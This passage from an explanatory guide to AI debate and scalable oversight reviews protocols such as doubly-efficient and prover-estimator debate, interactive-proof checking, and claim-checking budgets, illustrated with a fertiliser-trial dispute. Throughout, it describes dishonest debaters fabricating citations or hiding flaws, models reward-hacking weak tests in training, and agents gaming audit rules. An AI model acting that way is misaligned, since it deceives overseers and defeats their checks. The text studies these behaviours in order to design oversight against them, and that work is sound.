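Here the judge could settle the matter by running the fast test, but most long arguments have no such test. A debater may have a strong and correct feeling that an economic forecast is wrong, yet be unable to say which of its 300 assumptions caused the error.

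This leaves the judge without a good rule. If the judge accepts any argument in which the opponent can't identify a flaw, a dishonest debater can win with a long argument that contains a small error. If the judge rejects an argument whenever the opponent says it contains a flaw somewhere, a dishonest opponent can defeat every long argument, including correct ones, because the judge can't tell whether the opponent has detected a hidden flaw or is bluffing.

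It isn't clear how often language models would argue this way. Irving has said that experiments on scalable oversight since the original paper have been too underpowered to detect the problem, and he has called for datasets designed to provoke it. Debates about short stories are unlikely to provoke it, because the decisive passage is usually short and the opponent can quote it.

### Doubly-efficient debate

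Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a partial solution in 2023 called doubly-efficient debate. It restricts what debaters can argue about so that they don't need unlimited computing power.

The task has to be an explicit procedure with many small steps, some of which require human judgement. Suppose the procedure for finding fertiliser trials is to read 2,000 abstracts and ask of each one, "Does this describe a field trial of the product?" Alice carries out the procedure and publishes her answer for every abstract. Bob does the same and compares his answers with hers. If he disagrees about abstract 1,204, he names it, and the judge reads that abstract. At a minute per abstract, the judge spends one minute instead of about 33 hours.

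Alice can't hide an error from Bob, because the procedure determines the steps and Bob can do all of them himself. The honest side can win with work that grows only as a fixed power of the procedure's length, even if the other side has exponentially more computing power. The name comes from the fact that both the honest debater and the judge can work efficiently.

A more elaborate version covers judgements on which people differ. If 70% of people would answer yes to a question, the procedure treats the answer as random, with a 70% chance of yes. Alice must state these probabilities, and cross-examination stops her from adjusting them later. The guarantee then holds only if small changes in the probabilities have a limited effect on the final result.

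The main limitation is that somebody has to be able to write the procedure down, and the honest debater has to be able to finish it. Trying every possible divisor of a 600-digit number is a clear procedure that nobody could complete. A model might also recognise a promising drug from patterns in its training data without being able to turn that into steps a person could judge. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points to another assumption, that human judgements define what is correct. If people reliably get a step wrong, the protocol will treat their mistake as correct.

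### Prover-estimator debate

In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras returned to the harder case, in which the debater makes up its own argument and the opponent can't locate the flaw. In prover-estimator debate, the opponent no longer has to locate it. The two debaters have different jobs:

1. The prover, Alice, breaks her claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator, Bob, gives a probability that each subclaim is true.
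3. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.
4. She breaks that subclaim down further, and they repeat the process until the judge can check what is left.

Alice does well if the result shows she was right about the direction of Bob's error, so the exchange works rather like a bet.

Suppose Alice divides the possible divisors of N into 1,000 ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no divisor. Bob knows that exactly one range does contain a divisor but can't tell which, so he gives each claim a 99.9% chance of being true. These estimates imply one false claim on average, which matches his view that N isn't prime.

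Alice now has to choose a range and bet against his estimate. If she says that 99.9% is too low and the stake is a dollar, she wins a tenth of a cent when the range has no divisor and loses 99.9 cents when it does. Over all 1,000 ranges, her 999 small wins add up to 99.9 cents, the same amount she loses on the range with the divisor. Unless she knows more than Bob about where the divisor is, no bet gives her an advantage, so she can no longer win by presenting an argument that neither of them understands.

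The guarantee is that honesty is rewarded at equilibrium, when neither model can do better by changing its strategy, and that the honest side needs about as much computing power as its opponent. But an honest prover can succeed only if its argument is **stable**, which roughly means that the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny differences in the estimated probabilities.

The argument about divisors is unstable. Even if N were prime and Alice knew it, Bob could assign each of her claims a probability of 99.9%, and she would gain only a tenth of a cent by correcting him, even though the answer depends on the difference between 99.9% and 100%.

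An argument with independent lines of support is much more stable than a chain in which every step must hold. The table compares a chain of ten steps with a case based on ten independent pieces of evidence, any six of which are enough.

| Probability that each part is right | All ten steps must hold | Any six of ten pieces are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 82% | Over 99.9% |
| 90% | 35% | 99.8% |

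Lowering each estimate from 98% to 90% severely weakens the chain but hardly affects the other argument. A debater who expects an opponent to question its probabilities has a reason to offer several independent arguments. Li and colleagues' 2026 protocol also uses a conclusion's sensitivity to errors.

According to Brown-Cohen and Irving, the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. Without stability, an honest prover may fail to establish something true, but a dishonest one still has no incentive to lie. That is the better way for an oversight method to fail, but it could be a serious limitation if many important arguments are long chains. The honest prover also has to know the right answer to each subclaim when the debate reaches it, so a prover with a correct hunch would lose if it couldn't defend the details.

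The result also assumes that the models have finished learning to play this game well. If training stops earlier, for instance while the estimator is still badly calibrated, the prover may gain from bets that involve lying.

### Accepting a claim only on passed checks

All these protocols rely on an opponent. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, published in September 2026, considers a person reviewing the work of a single model. The person may ask for as many explanations as time allows, but only passed checks count towards acceptance. Each check must have a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the model says.

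The paper's main example is a conference schedule that a model claims has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, such as the rule that a speaker's two sessions must not overlap. The organiser then picks one requirement at random, checks the schedule against the original records for that requirement, and rejects the claim if the check fails. If the schedule violates at least one of the J requirements, the organiser has at least a 1/J chance of catching a violation.

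To decide when enough checks have passed, the organiser keeps a running score that starts at 1. Let q be the highest probability that a false claim passes a check when the person does it correctly, and let c be the lowest probability that the person does it correctly. Each pass multiplies the score by

1 ÷ (1 − c × (1 − q))

The organiser accepts the claim when the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the maximum tolerated chance of ever accepting a false claim. The paper proves that this limit holds no matter how the model adapts its answers. The score is not the probability that the claim is true.

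With 20 requirements, perfect checking and δ = 5%, the score has to reach 20, and each passed check multiplies it by only 1/0.95. Reaching 20 takes 59 random checks, but the organiser could check all 20 requirements in about a third of that time. Random checks are worthwhile only if each one has a good chance of exposing a false claim.

Freivalds' test for matrix multiplication is a better case. Multiplying two matrices (rectangular tables of numbers) with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns each takes a billion multiplications in the usual way. One can check a claimed product by multiplying both sides by the same random column of zeros and ones and comparing the results. This takes about three million multiplications and exposes a wrong answer at least half the time. Each time the product passes, the score doubles, so five passes bring it to 32, which is more than enough.

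Human mistakes make the method much less useful. A person who does each check correctly 90% of the time needs six passes instead of five. Because a single mistaken failure ends the review, a true claim is guaranteed only a 53% chance (0.9^6) of passing all six, even if the model always answers properly. At 99% accuracy, five passes are enough and the guaranteed chance is 95%. Adding checks makes a false claim less likely to get through, but also gives a true claim more chances to fail.

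The person may still want to follow up something suspicious the model has said. The paper allows this if a random check replaces the chosen question with some fixed probability. If this happens half the time with Freivalds' test, each round has at least a 25% chance of exposing a false claim, and a perfectly accurate checker needs 11 passes. The person's own questions might expose the error sooner, but the guarantee is based only on the random checks.

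The paper also reports simulations in which one language model questioned another about expert-level problems. Answers the questioner accepted without revision were more accurate than the others for some pairs of models but not all. The questioner also rejected most of the wrong answers that a model was told to defend. No people took part, so the simulations don't show how accurately a person would do the checks.

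This method needs a claim that is definitely true or false and a check with a calculable chance of catching an error. The subtraction in B's argument meets both conditions. But nobody can calculate how likely a random question is to expose an error in B's judgement that this farm would respond to water like other farms. An opponent who knows about soil would be more useful for checking that step, even though nobody could put a number on the opponent's chance of catching an error.

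### Can a weaker judge recognise good reasoning?

All of these methods break a hard argument into short steps that the judge is meant to be able to assess, but a short step may still be hard. A single line of advanced physics may depend on a concept that takes years to learn. If the judge can't tell whether that line is right, training will again reward whatever sounds right.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superhuman AI would be extremely dangerous, debated Irving for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) is an edited record of the debate. Yudkowsky opened by saying that aligning superhuman AI is probably beyond current human institutions or anything close to them, and Irving signalled that he strongly disagreed. They later discussed scalable oversight in depth. If weak judges can't supervise stronger systems, one of the main reasons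 for optimism disappears.

Irving and colleagues (2018) reply to the objection with an example from Go. A novice can't say whether a move by AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, is any good. But if a second copy of AlphaZero replies and the two finish the game, the novice can count the points and see who won. The judge needs to understand the rules and the final position, but not the strategy in between.

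"AI Safety via Debate" says that a debate should stop when one debater resigns because it sees no further statement that could change the judge's mind, not as soon as the judge feels able to decide. In the paper's holiday example, each new fact about the passport could have changed the judge's mind.

Go is an unusually favourable example, though, because everyone agrees on how to count the points and counting is easy. The physics debates of 2019 had no score to count, and they often depended on phrases like "the displacement due to the iceberg", which judges did not fully grasp. Language models have also failed at steps that should have been within their ability. One model that Elasky and colleagues tested as a judge dismissed a correct objection by citing a line of code that did not exist. A smaller step would not have helped that judge unless something outside it had run the code.

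People tend to evaluate arguments better when somebody else made them, according to work by Mercier and Sperber that *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites. This favours debate, which asks judges to evaluate arguments they didn't make. But the paper also cites a fact-checking study in which explanations from language models made people faster and led them to accept convincing but wrong answers. An explanation by itself is therefore weak protection against error. The same people might have done better with an opponent disputing the explanation, or with a check they could run themselves.

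The strength of the objection depends on what the judge has to do at the last step of the breakdown. The debaters' greater ability matters little if that step is doing a sum, running a program or comparing two records, but if it calls for a judgement, the judge has to be competent to make it. In the fertiliser dispute, B can divide the claim about this farm into claims about its soil, its rainfall and the type of crop. The judge can look up the rainfall, but may have no idea how much water a clay soil holds at the roots in a dry June. If that is the remaining question, further argument between A and B will mostly show which of them writes better. The judge should ask for a measurement or find a soil scientist, and leave that step undecided until then.

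## Choosing what to check when time is short

Finding a measurement or a soil scientist takes time, so a judge can usually follow up only a few of the claims in a debate. In a 2026 experiment with language models, checking a few claims led to worse verdicts than checking none.

The researcher had a model write page-length descriptions of three invented worlds, so that nobody could know the facts in advance. Each of the 106 questions about these worlds had a right answer and a plausible wrong one. One question was whether a blockade had left a trading power stronger or weaker than its rival. The debaters, two copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, both had the description and argued for opposite answers over three rounds. They debated each question three times, for a total of 318 debates.

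The judge could not see the description, but it could ask a checker, another copy of the same model, whether the description supported a particular statement. The checker could answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed". One judge was Llama 3.3 70B again, and the other was a Llama model about a ninth of its size. The table gives the share of debates the dishonest side won.

| Checks allowed | Larger judge | Smaller judge |
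|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 (39 debates only) | 0% | Not tested |

The larger judge made more than four times as many mistakes with one check as with no checks. It made no mistakes with 20 checks, but a judge with an error rate of 1.9% would still get all 39 debates right nearly half the time.

### Why a few checks can hurt

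The researcher read debates that a judge had decided correctly without checks but wrongly with them. For the larger judge, the checker had rejected a true or nearly true statement by the honest debater in about 60% of these cases. For example, the judge asked whether the text said that a body called the Directorate had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text said that the Directorate had paid but didn't say whether there was a dispute. The checker should have answered "not addressed", but it answered "no", which counted against the honest side.

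The smaller judge had a different problem. In about 80% of its cases, it asked the checker about a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater, then took the checker's confirmation as a sign that the dishonest debater was right overall.

Both judges gave a single result too much weight. Suppose a judge is 98% sure that one side is right, and the checker then rejects a claim that side's whole case depends on. If the checker rejects 90% of false claims and 10% of true ones, the odds that the side is right fall from 49:1 to about 5.4:1, so the judge should still be 84% sure.

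This was one person's experiment, reported on a forum, with models that were already old. With one check, the smaller judge got a net nine more debates wrong out of 318, which could be chance. A better checker might also remove most of the larger judge's errors, but it would not help a judge who asks about the wrong things, since the answers about irrelevant statements were correct.

A check is worth making only if its result could change the verdict. A **decisive claim** is one whose failure would change the verdict. Some arguments have many decisive claims, while others have none because several claims would have to fail together to change the verdict. This difference affects how many checks the judge needs.

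### Sampling the claims behind a conclusion

Li and colleagues built a debate protocol around this difference. In their example, a statistical assumption counts as justified if most of the correct papers in a field support it. Say there are 99 papers, and Alice claims that 66 of them are correct and support the assumption.

If there is no majority, at most 49 papers support the claim, so at least 17 of Alice's 66 do not. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, his chance of finding one that doesn't support the claim is at least 17/66, or about one in four, even if he has no idea which papers those are. With a one-in-four chance each time, eight independent picks will find at least one such paper about 90% of the time (1 − 0.75^8 ≈ 0.90).

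If Alice claims only 50 of the 99, a single error would reverse the result. Bob might have to read all 50 papers to find that error, so the protocol lets him win by showing that her argument is this fragile.

| Papers Alice claims, out of 99 | Fewest that must be false if there is no majority | Chance that one random check finds one | Independent checks for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 114 |
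| 55 | 6 | 11% | 20 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 8 |
| 80 | 31 | 39% | 5 |
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 4 |

Exaggerating doesn't solve Alice's problem. If 49 papers really support her, she needs only one false claim to reach 50, but then her argument is too fragile. She can make it look sturdier by claiming 80, but then 31 of her claims are false and Bob will soon find one.

The measure behind the table is **fractional block sensitivity**, written ρ, which comes from the study of how many questions an algorithm has to ask. To calculate it, give every subclaim i a weight tᵢ of zero or more. For any set of subclaims whose reversal would change the conclusion, the weights must add up to at least 1. Then ρ is the smallest total weight that meets this condition:

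ρ = min (t₁ + t₂ + … + t_q), with the weights in every such set adding up to at least 1

Here q is the number of subclaims. Bob picks subclaim i with probability tᵢ/ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting all her wrong subclaims would reverse it, so the weights tᵢ of those subclaims add up to at least 1. Bob's chance of picking a wrong subclaim is therefore at least 1/ρ.

For the 66 papers, each weight is 1/17 and ρ is 66/17, or about 4. In a chain of forty steps that must all hold, each step has a weight of 1, so ρ is 40. If Alice offers ten pieces of evidence and any six are enough, five would have to fail before her claim lost its support, so each has a weight of 1/5 and ρ is 2.

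Bob can also use the weights to divide his checks between unequal claims. Suppose a conclusion needs one measurement to be correct and at least two of three trials to be sound. The measurement gets a weight of 1 and each trial gets 1/2, for a total of 2.5. He should check the measurement 40% of the time and each trial 20% of the time.

### What the protocol costs

Papers can be hard to judge too, so the full protocol is a recursive debate. At each level, Alice says which of her subclaims are true, and her conclusion must follow from her answers by a rule everyone accepted at the start. Bob calculates ρ, and Alice loses if it exceeds an agreed limit. Otherwise, he uses the weights to draw the subclaim for the next level at random. After d levels, a person judges the last subclaim.

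At each of d levels, a false conclusion has at least a 1/ρ chance of leading to a false subclaim, so one run catches Alice with probability at least 1/ρ^d. For a question of length n, about ρ^d × log n runs, up to a constant factor, make it very unlikely that she goes undetected. With 99 subclaims at each of three levels and ρ = 4, one run catches her at least one time in 64, and 147 runs catch her at least 90% of the time. Checking every claim at the bottom level would mean judging 970,299 claims.

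This method avoids much of the trouble with obfuscated arguments, because Bob only has to understand the argument's structure, not find its flaw. It also guarantees that honest play is each debater's best strategy on every individual question, whatever the other debater does. Prover-estimator debate, which handles the same class of problems, guarantees honesty only on average and at equilibrium.

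Under this restriction, an honest debater can lose. If exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, Alice is right, but her argument is too sensitive and she has to find a less sensitive one. An honest Alice must also be able to answer every subclaim in her breakdown. When Bob wins on sensitivity, the judge should conclude only that Alice hasn't made her case. Li and colleagues consider the restriction natural where every step depends on fuzzy human judgement, because a conclusion that one misjudged paper could overturn deserves suspicion.

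There is also a proof that no protocol of this kind can do much better. If every level of the breakdown has a sensitivity of at least ρ, a checker that is right with probability 1 − ε, whether the claim is true or false, needs at least (1 − 2ε) × ρ^d human judgements. In the example, 90% reliability requires at least 52 judgements. This limit holds even if Bob is honest and the checker can see the entire breakdown in advance.

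The proof assumes that all the questions at the bottom are different and that human judgement is a black box, so the checker can ask for a verdict but can't examine how the person reaches it. A protocol could in principle do better by using some known regularity in people's judgements, but nobody has yet shown how.

### How little the judge may have to read

The judge can do far less of the work if the opponent knows where the error is. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the judge's share by **debate query complexity**, the smallest number of bits (single yes-or-no items) that a judge must read from the question and the transcript to decide correctly.

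Suppose Alice claims to know the result of a calculation with a million simple steps, each of which combines two bits into one. She writes down the result of every step. If she is wrong, Bob points to a step whose result doesn't follow from its two inputs. The judge reads 20 bits to identify the step, because 2^20 is just over a million, and three more for its two inputs and result. For a calculation with m steps, the judge reads at most log₂(m) + 3 bits, rounded up.

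A calculation a million times longer would add only 20 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every question debate can settle efficiently, the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. These questions form the class PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE plus a limited amount of extra help that depends only on the question's length.

The judge can't do much better than this. Each bit the judge reads can at most double the number of places they might look next. If the right answer depends on all of a million bits, a judge who reads fewer than 20 would never look at some of them, no matter what they read. Choosing at random where to look saves about three bits at most.

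These debaters have unlimited computing power and know exactly how the judge will decide. No one has tested the result with language models. The bits are also much simpler than most things a judge has to check, such as whether a farm would respond to water like other farms. For their protocol, Li and colleagues count the human judgements that Bob and the judge need together when Bob doesn't know where the error is, so the total is much higher.

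The judge should let the opponent choose most of the checks, since the opponent may be able to find the error. The judge should choose the rest at random, to look for errors that the opponent can't find.

### When random checks deter fabrication

A debater may also decide not to invent a source if it expects the judge to catch it. Let V be what the debater gains from a fabrication that nobody detects, L what it loses if the judge catches it, and p the chance of that. On average, the fabrication earns (1 − p) × V − p × L. It doesn't pay if

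p ≥ V ÷ (V + L)

If the gain and the penalty are equal, the judge has to catch at least half of all fabrications. If the penalty is four times the gain, one in five is enough.

Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, also include the cost of preparing each report. Honest research usually takes more work than invention, which makes invention more tempting. Their payoffs change the condition to p × (V + L) ≥ V + (cost of the honest report − cost of the false one), though the inequality printed in the paper swaps the two costs.

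Losing the debate may be too weak a penalty for fabricating evidence. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and an undetected fabrication would raise a debater's chance of winning to 70%. A debater who would win 40% of the time honestly gains 0.6 on average if the fabrication goes undetected and loses 0.8 if the judge catches it, so a 43% chance of detection is enough to deter it. A debater who would win only 10% of the time honestly gains 1.2 and loses just 0.2, because it would probably have lost anyway. Deterring that debater requires an 86% chance of detection. An extra penalty of 2 for fabrication lowers this to 35%.

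Governments set penalties in a similar way. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of Virginia, where a driver who evades a toll owes the toll plus up to $100. If the toll is $5 and the fee is $100, catching about one evader in 21 is enough to make evasion unprofitable. In the paper's model, an audit should be more likely the more a false report would bring in relative to the penalty. For a judge, this means being more likely to check a claim if it would win the debate.

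The chance p of catching a fabrication depends on how many there are. If a debater gives 20 citations, one of them fabricated, and the judge checks four at random, p is only 20%. If five are fabricated, the chance of catching at least one is 72%. Random checks are therefore worst at deterring a single fabrication, and a debater who cheats sensibly would use it to support a decisive claim. If only four of the 20 citations are decisive and the judge checks those four, the chance of catching such a fabrication rises to 100%, provided the check is reliable.

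Random checks work better against a habit of cheating. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), a method for catching companies that don't run a language model as promised, the number of checks is

N = log η ÷ log(1 − α × r)

where α is the share of cases that involve cheating, r is the chance that a check recognises one, and η is the acceptable chance of missing the cheating altogether. If a debater invents 10% of its citations and the checker recognises 90% of inventions, 32 random checks will expose it 95% of the time. If the checker recognises only 1%, the number is about 3,000. Neither figure depends on how many debates there are, so a team that runs thousands of them can afford this. The formula assumes that the checker never makes a false accusation.

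### Does deterrence work on language models?

Bańka and Chudziak tested their idea with two copies of GPT-4.1. One acted as a trader and proposed trades, and the other acted as a risk manager and checked the trader's claims 30% of the time. At most 1.2% of the trades the risk manager approved broke the rules, even when the gain from cheating was twice the penalty. The researchers attribute this low rate to deterrence.

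With a gain of 2 and a penalty of 1, the checks would need a 67% chance of detecting cheating to deter it, more than twice the chance they could provide. When the risk manager checked only one of the four claims in a report, the checks found no problems, yet bad approvals were just as rare. It seems more likely that bad approvals were rare because the trader seldom tried to cheat in ways that could lead to one.

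Training is a better test, because a model that is rewarded for cheating will learn to cheat more. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, trained models on programming problems using a test that took few resources to run but that the models could trick, for example by supplying their own testing code. They had the resources to run a reliable test on only about a third of the answers that passed the first one. About a quarter of the answers were already cheats when the experiment began.

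The models wrote 16 answers to each problem, and training reinforced those that scored above the group's average. A pass scored 3.5 points and an ordinary failure 0.5. If a caught cheat also scored 0.5, a group in which every pass was a caught cheat had identical scores, so the model learned nothing from it. Lowering the score for a caught cheat to −2.5 put it below an ordinary failure, so training pushed the model away from cheating.

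The choice of which answers to test reliably also mattered. Training pushes hardest towards a cheat when few of the other answers in its group pass. By the researchers' formula, the push is nearly four times as strong when the cheat is the only pass out of 16 as when eight answers pass. When the groups with the fewest passes were tested first, cheating fell close to zero within about ten training steps in all three runs. Testing groups in random order, with the same penalty and budget rule, left 36% to 52% of answers as cheats and used about twice as many reliable tests.

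These were small models writing code, not debaters, and the reliable test made no mistakes the models could exploit. A team that trains debaters could still try the same approach by checking more of a side's wins in matchups it usually loses, because training would probably reinforce an undetected fabrication most strongly there.

### Who should choose the claims

A judge might ask the debaters to mark their most important claims, then check those. But this gives a debater a reason to leave a shaky claim unmarked. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a similar problem. They asked models how much each part of a question had influenced their answer, then changed some parts to see whether the answer changed.

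When the tests went mainly to the parts that a model called important, even an accurate report could lose points because the tests were noisy. A simulated agent that maximised its score reported 37% of the influences as zero. Giving it a bonus for each influence it reported made it exaggerate instead. Setting aside 10% of the tests for parts chosen without regard to the report made about 98% of its reports truthful, without increasing the total number of tests.

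Five commercial models followed incentives when they were shown the payoff for each possible report, but followed the same incentives much less when they had to work out the payoffs from the rules. So current debaters may not exploit a bad checking rule unprompted. Training could teach them to, however, and setting aside a tenth of the checks is a small precaution against that.

### A procedure for the judge

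The judge can combine these results in six steps:

1. Write down the verdict you would give now and the claims it depends on. Assume that each claim is false and decide again. If the verdict stays the same, the claim isn't decisive. Treat claims that back each other up as a group.
2. Ask each debater which of the other side's claims it would challenge, and why. If an informed opponent accepts a claim that hurts its own case, that claim is a low priority.
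3. For each decisive claim, estimate the chance that a check would overturn it and divide by the minutes the check would take. Start with the highest result.
4. Before opening a source, write down what you will conclude if it supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't address it.
5. Keep about a tenth of the checks, and at least one, for a claim picked at random from the whole debate. Tell the debaters in advance that you will do this and what the penalty for fabrication is.
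6. After each check, go through the list again. Stop when nothing you still have time to check could change the verdict.

Suppose the judge in the fertiliser dispute has 20 minutes and leans towards B, who argues that water explains the higher yields. The chances in the table are the judge's rough guesses.

| B's claim | Would the verdict change if it failed? | Chance that it fails | Minutes to check | Chance of changing the verdict, per minute |
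|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrigation alone raises yields by about 10% | Yes | 40% | 10 | 4% |
| Only the treated plots had irrigation | Yes | 2% | 1 | 2% |
| This farm would respond to water like other farms | Yes | 30% | 60 | 0.5% |
| The season was unusually dry | No | 10% | 2 | 0 |
| The manufacturer paid for the trial | No | 20% | 5 | 0 |

The judge spends 11 minutes reading the irrigation trial and then the table in the report, and two more on a random check of the weather records. Even if all three support B, the verdict depends on how this farm responds to water, which the judge can't settle in the remaining seven minutes. The judge should say in the verdict that nobody has checked the claim about the farm's response.

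## Writing the scoring criteria

A judge may run out of time before checking a claim, such as B's claim that this farm would respond to water like other farms. The scoring criteria should specify before the debate starts whether an unchecked claim earns some credit, no credit or a penalty. The criteria also affect what debaters do, because training reinforces whatever wins under them.

The question put to the judge affects what debaters learn to do. Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025), in *Debatable Intelligence*, asked 23 language models to rate 631 debate speeches from 1 to 5 according to whether each was a good opening speech for its side. They did this mainly to compare the models' ratings with those of people who had answered the same question about the same speeches. They also had GPT-4.1 write new speeches, and the best judge from each family of models rated these above speeches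 by expert human debaters. Rewarding debaters for high ratings on this question would teach them to write good speeches for either side, including the false one.

If the judge is supposed to find the right answer, the criteria have to cover both cited evidence and constructed arguments. They can do this in at least four ways.

| Rule | What a citation earns | What the debater's own reasoning earns |
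|---|---|---|
| Citations first | More than reasoning | Credit only where citations leave the point open |
| Verified facts only | The status of a fact, once the judge has checked it | Credit for what follows from the facts |
| Survival under checking | Whatever the check shows | Whatever the check shows |
| Trained judge | Whatever the judge has learned to give it | Whatever the judge has learned to give it |

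### Citations first

*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) used a ranking of this kind in 60 policy debates between ten language models. The debaters' instructions ranked specific statistics, named examples and verifiable cases with dates or numbers as the strongest evidence. Expert testimony with a clear source came next, and the third and weakest level included general examples and unsupported theoretical claims.

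This ranking rewards claims that look checkable, whether or not anyone checks them. A debater who invented a figure of 37.4% would have ranked above one who honestly said "about a third". The six judges were two copies each of three AI models. They had instructions to decide only from the text of the debate, and none of them could look up a statistic.

The judges' instructions didn't include the ranking, and they warned against automatically preferring real-world examples to arguments from principle. The debaters also read that an unanswered argument counts as conceded, while the judges had to consider how strong the argument was in the first place. The debaters were therefore preparing to meet different criteria from those the judges were given. This did little harm in an experiment on debaters' confidence, but a team training debaters should give both sides and the judge the same criteria.

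Rahman and colleagues used a milder version. Their debaters could earn points for citing sources properly and for exposing flaws in the opponent's logic, and they lost points for unsupported claims and misrepresented evidence. In the same instructions, the researchers reminded debaters that the main objective was winning, not absolute honesty.

Under a strict version of the rule, debaters would learn to find a number for every point and to prefer a precise source to a relevant one. They would also learn to present an inference as if it were part of the quotation. Debater A has already done this by quoting a difference in yields as if the report also established its cause.

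The rule is easy to apply, and it stops a debater from winning through fluent writing alone. The experiment by Khan and colleagues also gives it some support, because a model judge was most accurate when the debaters could only quote. But the questions were about what a story said, so the right quotation often came close to answering them. The rule fails when the sources are accurate and the dispute is about what they show.

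### Verified facts only

A second approach gives evidence and argument separate roles. Only material that the judge has checked can establish a fact, however plausible a debater's assertion sounds. The judge then credits debaters' reasoning for what they infer from those facts.

American courts make a similar distinction. Judges tell jurors that the lawyers' statements and arguments are not evidence. A lawyer may argue about what the evidence shows, but the facts have to come from witnesses, documents and other exhibits. If a lawyer misremembers what a witness said, the jurors should rely on their own memory of it. To show a jury that irrigation raises yields by 10%, B's lawyer would have to call an agronomist, whom A's lawyer could then question.

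The comparison has limits. Courts admit testimony without first establishing that it is true, and jurors may disbelieve it. Similarly, verifying a quote doesn't establish that what it says is true, and the judge may disbelieve it.

In American policy debate, a competitive format in schools and universities, debaters call a quoted passage with its source a "card" and their own reasoning an "analytic". A debater can beat a card with an analytic, for instance by pointing out that the card is about a different country or shows only a correlation. Judges may ask to read a card after the round, and a debater who fabricates or distorts one can lose for that reason alone.

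Judges in competitive debating often treat an argument as accepted if the other side doesn't answer it, a convention that would suit AI oversight badly. If A makes twelve quick claims and B has room to answer eight, A gets credit for four claims that nobody has examined. Students learn from this to answer everything their opponents say, but it teaches an AI debater to make more claims than its opponent can answer.

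If only verified facts counted, debaters would learn to find a source for each premise and to use few premises. They might also learn to disguise factual claims as reasoning. For example, "Since the plots were otherwise comparable, the fertiliser must be responsible" sounds like an inference, but its first half is a factual claim that needs a source. The judge should identify such claims and ask for support.

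In the experiment described in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, the amount debaters quoted stayed roughly constant during training, even though the judge was instructed to trust only verified quotes and debaters could quote as much as they liked. Radhakrishnan would have added a penalty or a limit if the amount had risen sharply.

A criterion that favors verified evidence depends on what "verified" means. In one version of their instructions, Rahman and colleagues told model judges that evidence counted as verified if the debater had highlighted it and attached a web address. The debaters did both themselves, so neither was an independent check. Judges with this instruction were still right in 78.5% of debates, perhaps because the experimenters supplied the sources. A debater trained to win under the same instruction could attach a real address to an invented finding.

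Even with a proper check, the rule fails in two situations. It gives no credit to a true premise that no source states, which favours the side with more literature to cite. It also lets an accurate quotation from a bad study count as fact unless the judge checks the study too.

### Survival under checking

The judge can instead ignore where a claim came from and score it by how well it holds up under a suitable check. A quotation from a discredited paper would then lose to a calculation the debater did during the debate, if the calculation is correct.

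The right way to check a claim depends on what type of claim it is. *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) proposes a standard record for an AI system's reasoning that requires someone to identify a claim's type before testing it. The record also includes the evidence offered, the tests that failed, any missing evidence and the verdict. One example separates an argument about music lessons into an association, the effect of an intervention and a recommendation. The paper reports no results on whether the format leads to better decisions.

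The same distinctions apply to the fertiliser example. "Treated plots yielded 12% more" describes an association, and the report is enough to settle it. "The fertiliser raised yields" is a causal claim, so A also needs some reason to think that nothing else caused the difference. "Farmers should buy the fertiliser" is a recommendation that also depends on prices. A single quotation about yields passes the check only for the first claim.

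Under this rule, debaters would learn to make claims that a judge can test and to break difficult claims into testable parts, which is close to what recursive debate was designed to encourage. The rule also treats citations and arguments fairly, since neither gains or loses points for its type.

Scoring debaters by the share of their claims that pass is easy to exploit. If A makes ten trivial claims that all pass, and B makes two important ones, of which one passes, A scores 100% and B scores 50%, even if none of A's claims bears on the answer. The judge should therefore score only decisive claims.

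Checking also takes time and can go wrong. A judge who can make only three checks can score only three claims. It is safest to give unchecked claims neither credit nor a penalty. If unchecked claims earn credit, debaters will learn to make claims that sound likely but take an hour to test.

### The fertiliser dispute under three rules

The table scores the original dispute, in which B had no source for the 10% figure.

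| Claim | Citations first | Verified facts only | Survival under checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the treated plots yielded 12% more | Top level | Established | Passes |
| A: the fertiliser caused the difference | Gains credibility from the quotation | Doesn't follow from the facts | Fails as argued |
| B: only the treated plots had irrigation | Top level, but not about yields | Established | Passes |
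| B: water could explain some or all of the difference | Bottom level | Follows from the facts | Passes |
| B: irrigation alone raises yields by about 10% | Bottom level | Earns nothing | Earns nothing until someone checks it |
| Outcome | A wins | A's causal claim fails | A's causal claim fails |

Citations first favours A because A has the only sourced figure about yields. B's table is just as well sourced, but it matters only because of what B infers from it, and the rule ranks inference below the quoted result. Prasad and Nguyen partly guarded against this by telling debaters they would have to prove causal links. A judge who took that instruction seriously might side with B, but would be overriding the ranking.

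The other two rules give B credit for the irrigation point, which the judge can confirm in A's own source. B can make this point without the 10% figure, because if two things differed between the plots, the 12% alone can't show that the fertiliser was responsible.

The judge can conclude that A hasn't shown that the fertiliser had an effect, but can't tell from the trial report whether it did.

The two rules would give different results if another laboratory had found that the scales used at harvest were faulty. The 12% figure would still be a verified quote from the report, so a judge who counts only verified facts might still treat it as established. A judge who counts only claims that survive checking would mark it as failed.

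### When a measurement should beat an argument

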